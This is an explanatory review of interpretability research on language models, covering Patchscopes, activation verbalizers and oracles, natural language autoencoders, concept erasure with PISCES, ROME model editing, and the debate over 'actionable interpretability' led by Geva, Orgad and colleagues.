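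In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman, Geva and colleagues investigated why the failures happen. They built 82,020 two-step queries, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and tested six LLaMA and Pythia models. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any query that a model still answered correctly after they removed part of it (here, "Imagine" or "the performer of"). They then compared queries the model got right with queries it got wrong despite answering each step correctly on its own.

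Using the entity-description Patchscope, they could decode the intermediate answer, such as John Lennon from the representation of "Imagine", in 41% to 78% of cases, usually from early layers. The final answer, in this example Yoko Ono, appeared at the last position only in later layers. On queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the intermediate answer appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the final answer at layer 16.9, out of 40 layers. Attention knockout and other tests suggested that information about the intermediate answer moves to the last position in the middle layers.

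This suggests that the model may fail because it identifies Lennon too late, after the computation has passed the layers that could supply his spouse. Each layer has its own parameters, so a fact stored in an early layer is unavailable to later ones. To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues introduced back-patching, which takes a representation from a later layer, puts it back at the same position in an earlier layer, and runs the model on from there. At least one pair of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and position.

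Those figures are upper limits, because the researchers looked for a successful pair of layers after the fact, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs to try. The authors say that back-patching is not yet a practical method and that step-by-step prompting would be far more effective. The direct evidence that the first step happens too late is mixed. Failed queries had a later average layer for that step in only four of the six models, and in one of those the difference was just 0.2 layers. The back-patching results are stronger evidence, because the successful patches at the last position mostly ran from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the first step happens late.

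Even the claim that the first step happens early depends on how one interprets a Patchscope. The vector from layer 8 may encode only "the performer of Imagine", and the target model may work out "John Lennon" after the patch. In that case, the original run might not have identified Lennon until several layers later.

### Where the description comes from

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) turned this ambiguity into a general objection. Information is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. They worry that the verbaliser, the model that writes the description, may recover the input text from the vector and then answer from its own knowledge, so that the description contains nothing new about the model under study.

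One premise is that the usual tests can be passed without privileged information from inside the model. Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the input text and the question, but no internal vectors, and tested it on six kinds of fact used in earlier work. It averaged 64%, against 38% for Patchscopes and 64% for a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations (another name for hidden representations). With a Mistral model the figures were 68%, 27% and 61%. The same point applies to the attribute experiment in *Patchscopes*, which kept only facts that GPT-J could complete from text, so a text-only baseline would score 100% by construction. The experiment shows that the vector identifies the United States, but cannot show that it contains "New York City".

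The objection also depends on the vectors holding enough of the text. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from layer-15 representations and then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. This matched the trained verbaliser on most tasks when the reconstruction used the representations of all tokens, and on about half when it used a single token's representation, as in Patchscopes. Text recovery could therefore explain much of the verbalisers' success, though the test doesn't show that they work this way.

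The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which only one of the two models was trained on the relevant facts. Li and colleagues first trained the model under study on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. A verbaliser without that training scored zero on all six attributes. They then trained only the verbaliser on the biographies. A faithful verbaliser should have scored zero, but Patchscopes scored between 24% and 50%.

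Both results are less decisive than they look. A score of zero shows that the verbaliser failed only if the vector contained the attribute, and it may not have, since linear probes did poorly on a related version of the data. In the reversed test, some correct answers could be luck, because the enlarged dataset built to train such verbalisers had at most ten values per attribute and Patchscopes gets credit if any of its many outputs is right. But the trained verbaliser, which gives only one output, still scored 12% to 45%, so at least some of its answers probably came from its own knowledge.

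When the source and target are the same model, a Patchscope can show that the model can get the answer from the vector, whichever layers compute it. Showing that the vector already held the answer in the original run requires further controls. Claims about where and when a model recalls something depend on this second point, so they are the most vulnerable to the objection.

### Models trained to explain activations

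The main reply was *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's activations along with a question and answers in words. Karvonen and colleagues treat Patchscopes as the untrained version of this method. They trained their oracles on about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about hidden instructions, answered yes/no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after a given point.

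They then repeated the invented-people test on their own version of the data. The oracle had seen only the original model's activations and had never learned the facts, so it could not answer from its own knowledge. Accuracy in the open models rose from about 5% without training to 14% with it, and reached 35% in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In another test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. These results refute the strongest form of the objection, that verbalisers convey no privileged information. But the oracle was still wrong most of the time, and it answers even when its confidence is low.

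Other researchers had less success with the released oracles, which performed at or near chance on three tasks where recovering nearby text could not help, according to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. A longer account, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test with 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", taken from a model's reasoning about a maths problem. The phrases were identical whether or not the problem left out essential information, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It did better when the researchers shifted a model's activations towards a "pirate" concept, too weakly to change its text noticeably. The oracle detected the change and a model reading only the text did not, so the oracle had access to the kind of privileged information that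 Li and colleagues asked for.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training questions to ask about reasoning the model had not yet written, so that the oracle could not get the answer from nearby words. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The new oracles are less vague but still often make things up. On the secret-word task, asking ten times and keeping only answers that at least eight samples agreed on raised precision from 46.6% to 94.3%, but meant discarding about four-fifths of the items.

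Anthropic's natural language autoencoders can be trained without questions that have known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. Their systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. However, the descriptions contain false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

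Good reconstruction does not answer the objection either. The rebuilding model starts as a copy of the early and middle layers of the model under study, so if the description just repeated the input, the copy could process it much as the original did and arrive at a similar vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

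Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have better evidence, because they checked descriptions against something other than the text they came from. One check was an intervention. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The poem changed accordingly about half the time. In another case, descriptions of a model that answered English prompts in Russian mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any plausible cue. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which translated prompts had untranslated answers.

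However, they don't fully separate the two models' knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its verbaliser starts from the same base model as the one it describes, and so shares its assumptions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses one decoder for several model families, with a small adapter for each, but a decoder from another family still has knowledge of its own. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct the source text from an activation, and a separate model with fixed parameters then answers questions from that text. A reader can see the text an answer is based on, but anything in the activation that the text leaves out is lost.

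## Actionable interpretability: judging research by what it lets people do

Interpretability gave Anthropic researchers something to act on when written descriptions of a model's activations led them to faulty training data. Critics complain that such cases are rare. Since 2024, Geva and her colleagues have addressed this complaint, first by measuring how much other researchers use interpretability findings and then by proposing a different standard of success. In her article for the news site Ynet, Geva writes that she wants to use the field's findings to build more capable AI that people can still inspect and control.

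### From a citation study to a position paper

In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, with Geva as last author, examined how interpretability affects the rest of language-processing research. They collected all papers from two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, plus every paper that cites them or that they cite, for 185,384 papers in total. They also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability, and sorted 556 influential or influenced papers by theme.

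The results were mostly favourable. A random interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random machine-translation paper from the same year. Among respondents outside the field, 60% said interpretability work gave them research ideas. Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it but still possible. However, 28 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the field showed no strong influence from any interpretability work. A quarter of those who answered a question about what was missing wanted a more unified picture. The next most common answers were practical use, better models and actionability.

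Mosbach and colleagues also looked at papers outside the field that drew heavily on its ten most-cited works. Over 33% of these papers proposed new methods, and the team offers them as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not improve models. This evidence is limited because an automatic tool judged which citations were influential, and the team classified the papers by title and abstract, which rarely show whether a finding changed a design. Their definition of the field also includes studies of models' external behavior, such as datasets that test for stereotypes, so the figure is weak evidence about research on hidden representations in particular.

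The Workshop on Actionable Interpretability was held at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, on 19 July 2025. The organisers asked for papers on practical applications and for comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They also invited critics who doubted that actionability should be a goal at all. The scheduled talks included Schwettmann's *AI Investigators for Understanding AI Systems* (2025) and Byron Wallace's "What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?" Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who objected that the work was not actionable enough. The share may be different in the field as a whole, because the authors had chosen a workshop on this theme and the reviewers knew to look for the problem.

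Orgad and colleagues drew partly on the workshop's discussions for their position paper, *Position: Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, which was accepted to ICML 2026. They argue that the field lacks criteria for success more than it lacks methods. They also give a more pessimistic account of the 2024 study than the original paper did, saying it shows that interpretability's influence is mainly conceptual, even though Mosbach and Geva worked on both papers. The two readings are compatible because most citations to influential interpretability papers only provide background, and the 33% figure comes from a sample chosen for strong influence.

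The organisers scheduled the follow-up, the Workshop on Actionable Interpretability (2026), for 9 October 2026 at COLM, a language-model conference in San Francisco. Geva is one of the seven organisers, all of whom co-wrote the position paper.

### What counts as actionable

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if its insights about a model inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability. An insight can be a finding, an explanation or a method. An action is a decision that people make in response to the insight and that "would not have been taken otherwise". If a developer was going to retrain a faulty model anyway, even an accurate explanation of the fault has not guided that action.

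Actionability varies along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. A remark that a finding could help safety research scores low, and exact instructions with code score high. Validation is how well the evidence shows that the action is useful for something other than interpretability. A proposal can be concrete without being validated, as when researchers describe exactly how to change a training procedure but never try it.

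An older line of research, actionable explainability, uses "actionable" differently. When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, an explanation is actionable in this sense if it identifies a change the applicant could make, such as earning a higher income. The newer definition also covers actions on the model itself. For example, a developer who discovers that the model relies on applicants' postcodes could correct it for everyone.

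### Barriers and baselines

Some of the barriers come from incentives. Conferences accept interpretability papers that offer only a new method, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Other barriers come from the research itself. Much of it, including Geva's papers from 2021 to 2023, studies how small models predict a single next token, whereas people use models to write long texts.

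The methods are also hard to use. They require specialist knowledge and usually access to a model's parameters, which companies often keep private for their strongest models. Access is less of a problem inside those companies, and Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude as a validated use. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, a talk at the 2025 workshop, Wong said that experts in other fields do not know what to do with the explanations, which do not match the way they think.

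The most demanding criterion in Orgad and colleagues' position paper is that an interpretability method has to beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. Researchers often compare interpretability methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The main evidence that comparing with ordinary alternatives matters comes from AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues for steering language models (pushing their output in a chosen direction), where prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods.

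AxBench covers only one kind of task, though. If a developer wants a model to write about a certain subject, few methods work better than asking it to. Prompting is much less useful for removing knowledge from a model that other people will download, because they can write their own prompts.

### Geva's papers against the standard

In their position paper, Orgad and colleagues give low ratings on both dimensions to Geva's 2021 work on feed-forward layers as memories. That work recommended no specific action, so there was nothing to validate, but they credit it with pointing later researchers towards model editing.

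In the 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues reasoned that if value vectors promote concepts, strengthening those that promote harmless ones should make toxic text less likely. They spent under five minutes searching the vocabulary projections of GPT-2's value vectors for lists of positive words such as "safe" and "thank", and picked ten vectors. They fixed the coefficients of those ten at 3, a high value, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text. An automatic classifier scored the continuations. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

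| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors picked by automatic toxicity scores | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Banned-word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

Self-debiasing adds text that encourages toxicity to the prompt, then suppresses the words that this text makes more likely. The hand-picked vectors therefore beat a prompting baseline, though perplexity was higher, and Geva and colleagues did not compare them with fine-tuning. Vectors selected automatically, just for being non-toxic, cut toxicity by only 10%. This suggests that the improvement depended on the concepts in the hand-picked vectors and did not come simply from disturbing the model. It also means that the result depends on one small set of vectors that people chose by eye. The toxicity score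 does not measure whether the continuations still made sense as replies to the prompts, and Geva and colleagues warn against using the method in the real world without further work.

The second application was meant to save computation by stopping a model once it had settled on its final answer, which often happens before the last layer. Geva and colleagues grouped similar value vectors into clusters and recorded which clusters were most active when the answer had settled. Their rule stopped the 16-layer WikiLM when a new input showed a similar pattern. It gave the same answer as the full model 94.1% of the time and, in those cases, saved 20% of the layers on average. Simple classifiers trained on hidden representations reached 94.4% and saved 18.8%. The rule was more consistent between runs, but it hardly improved on a method that needs no theory of value vectors. The repair of two-step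 answers with Patchscopes was also more a demonstration than a tool.

Geva's strongest case is PISCES, a method for erasing a concept from a model's parameters. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the problem that one value vector can mix several concepts. Deleting the whole vector would damage unrelated knowledge, so they edit part of it:

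1. A sparse autoencoder supplies candidate features. The researchers use vocabulary projection to find those whose top or bottom tokens concern the target, such as Harry Potter, and check the selection by hand.
2. They apply the autoencoder to each value vector and select the vectors in which a target feature is strong relative to its maximum in any value vector.
3. In the selected vectors, they replace the feature's strength with a negative number.
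4. They rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

The researchers erased eleven concepts from two models and compared PISCES with four other methods, including ELM and RMU, which remove knowledge through further training. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy on the erased concept after the researchers retrained the model on texts about that concept, with the answers to the test questions removed.

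| Model | Method | Erased concept | Similar topics | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0% | 53.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2% | 71.1% | 103.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3% | 86.7% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7% | 87.6% | 65.4% |

Before retraining, PISCES and RMU are nearly tied in Llama. PISCES has a clear advantage in the last column, where the other two methods lose most or all of their effect. But PISCES models still recover more than half of their original accuracy when retrained on texts that do not contain the answers, so much of the knowledge must still be there or be easy to reconstruct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the erasure as reducing accuracy to near chance but does not mention this recovery.

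PISCES works only as well as the features it finds. It did best on concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the autoencoder had clear features, and worse on uranium, for which it did not. That is a serious limitation if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. The method also leaves attention heads untouched, although they seem to store some facts as well. Still, it specifies an exact action and tests it against methods from outside interpretability, and Orgad and colleagues cite it as high on both dimensions. (Geva and Fazl Barez are authors of both papers.)

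### Did the insight guide the action?

Model editing is the position paper's main example of a practical result from the memory view, and also the hardest to assess. ROME, a 2022 method by Kevin Meng and colleagues, treats the value vectors of one feed-forward layer as a memory and changes them slightly so that the model gives a new answer about a chosen subject. For example, an edit could make a model state that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the test that restores clean representations in a noisy prompt, to choose which layer to edit. Their later method, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers.

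*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) showed that causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, barely predicts how well the fact can be edited there. The team, which included Ghandeharioun, later a first author of the Patchscopes paper, used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well ROME could install a false answer there. If facts were best edited where they are stored, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

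Part of the reason may be that ROME almost always works. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there is little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain. Tracing still never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

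Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. This hypothesis fits the later finding that separate sets of layers can each support recall of the same attribute.

Only some interpretability insights guided the edits. The view of feed-forward layers as memories gave ROME its basic design, which is to write a new association into one of those layers. Causal tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other tokens. Without that research, plausibly nobody would have made these particular edits, although this is hard to test. But tracing an individual fact does not tell an editor which layer to change.

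This result also weakens the argument in Orgad and colleagues' position paper that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects how the model works. ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact, so a successful edit cannot confirm that the fact was stored there. Researchers would need to show that acting on the insight works better than acting somewhere else. The paper's criterion of specificity requires this comparison, but many studies that use edits to check their findings do not make it.

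Hase and colleagues still think interpretability will probably improve editing methods at some point. They tested only two older models, on short factual prompts.

### What interpretability is for

David Bau, one of the researchers behind ROME, defended curiosity-driven research in a 2025 essay. According to Orgad and colleagues, he argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will turn out to be useful. Geva's 2021 paper is good evidence for this, because it scores low on both dimensions but influenced ROME and PISCES. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to keep track of actionability and do not expect every paper to deliver it. Mosbach and colleagues addressed their earlier recommendations to the field as a whole and said that they were not a checklist for individual papers. The 2026 paper, however, ends with a checklist for individual researchers, which a strict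 reviewer could use to reject a paper like Geva's from 2021.

Some researchers deny that understanding needs a further use. One respondent to the 2024 survey wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." *is interpretability for control or for science* (2025), a blog post by someone who attended the ICML workshop, reports that a panellist there joked that anyone who did not believe in scientific understanding could "go add more GPUs or something". The audience applauded, though every panellist then admitted that the matter was more complicated.

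The post takes up a distinction from Been Kim's opening talk between interpretability, which helps people understand what a machine has learned, and control, which brings the machine's representations closer to human ones. The blogger thinks the workshop paid too little attention to the experts who can use what interpretability reveals. For example, in one medical dataset, an interpretable model rated asthma patients as less likely to die of pneumonia. A doctor can recognise this as a misleading correlation, but a machine-learning researcher might not.

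The position paper's definition covers both aims. The paper's examples include a study in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. But the definition excludes understanding that nobody acts on, which is what the defenders of pure science value.

Others think the definition is too broad because safety is the only goal that counts. In their view, research that makes models more capable may add to the danger. Orgad and colleagues answer that interpretability should serve human users, which includes both safety and performance. This answer states a different priority but doesn't address the worry about capabilities. Research meant to improve safety can also be misused. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that concept erasure could be used for censorship, and the 2022 paper notes that its method for changing a model's output could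 be abused.

Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a "pragmatic" approach in 2025. They would choose specific problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal, rather than only trying to reverse-engineer models. Orgad and colleagues mostly treat this view as allied with their own, and the two differ largely in emphasis. Nanda's group starts with the problem to be solved, while Orgad's group, in its position paper, also asks how existing insights could be used.

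Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that both proposals are too vague. Suppose an auditor must judge whether a model's training data included toxic comments. Hullman would have researchers state the possible facts, the available decisions, the evidence the auditor sees, how they score each decision, and how the evidence relates to the facts. They can then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do.

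If half of all models had toxic training data, an auditor who knew only that would judge a given model correctly 50% of the time. If an ideal reasoner with all the evidence would be right 55% of the time, an explanation could add at most five points, so a disappointing result would be weak evidence against the method. The same result would be strong evidence against it if the ideal reasoner would be right 95% of the time. Hullman also finds that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then judge them by another.

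Geva argues that an explanation cannot raise the ideal score, since it only helps people extract information already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. This claim needs qualifying, because two models can produce the same text from different internal states, as in the "pirate" test of an activation oracle. The ideal score then depends on whether the auditor's evidence includes the model's internals.

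Hullman's framework is compatible with the position paper's and would make the paper's checklist more exact, especially the instructions to define a goal and validate an action. It does not determine which decisions are worth studying, and Hullman accepts that this choice will remain subjective.
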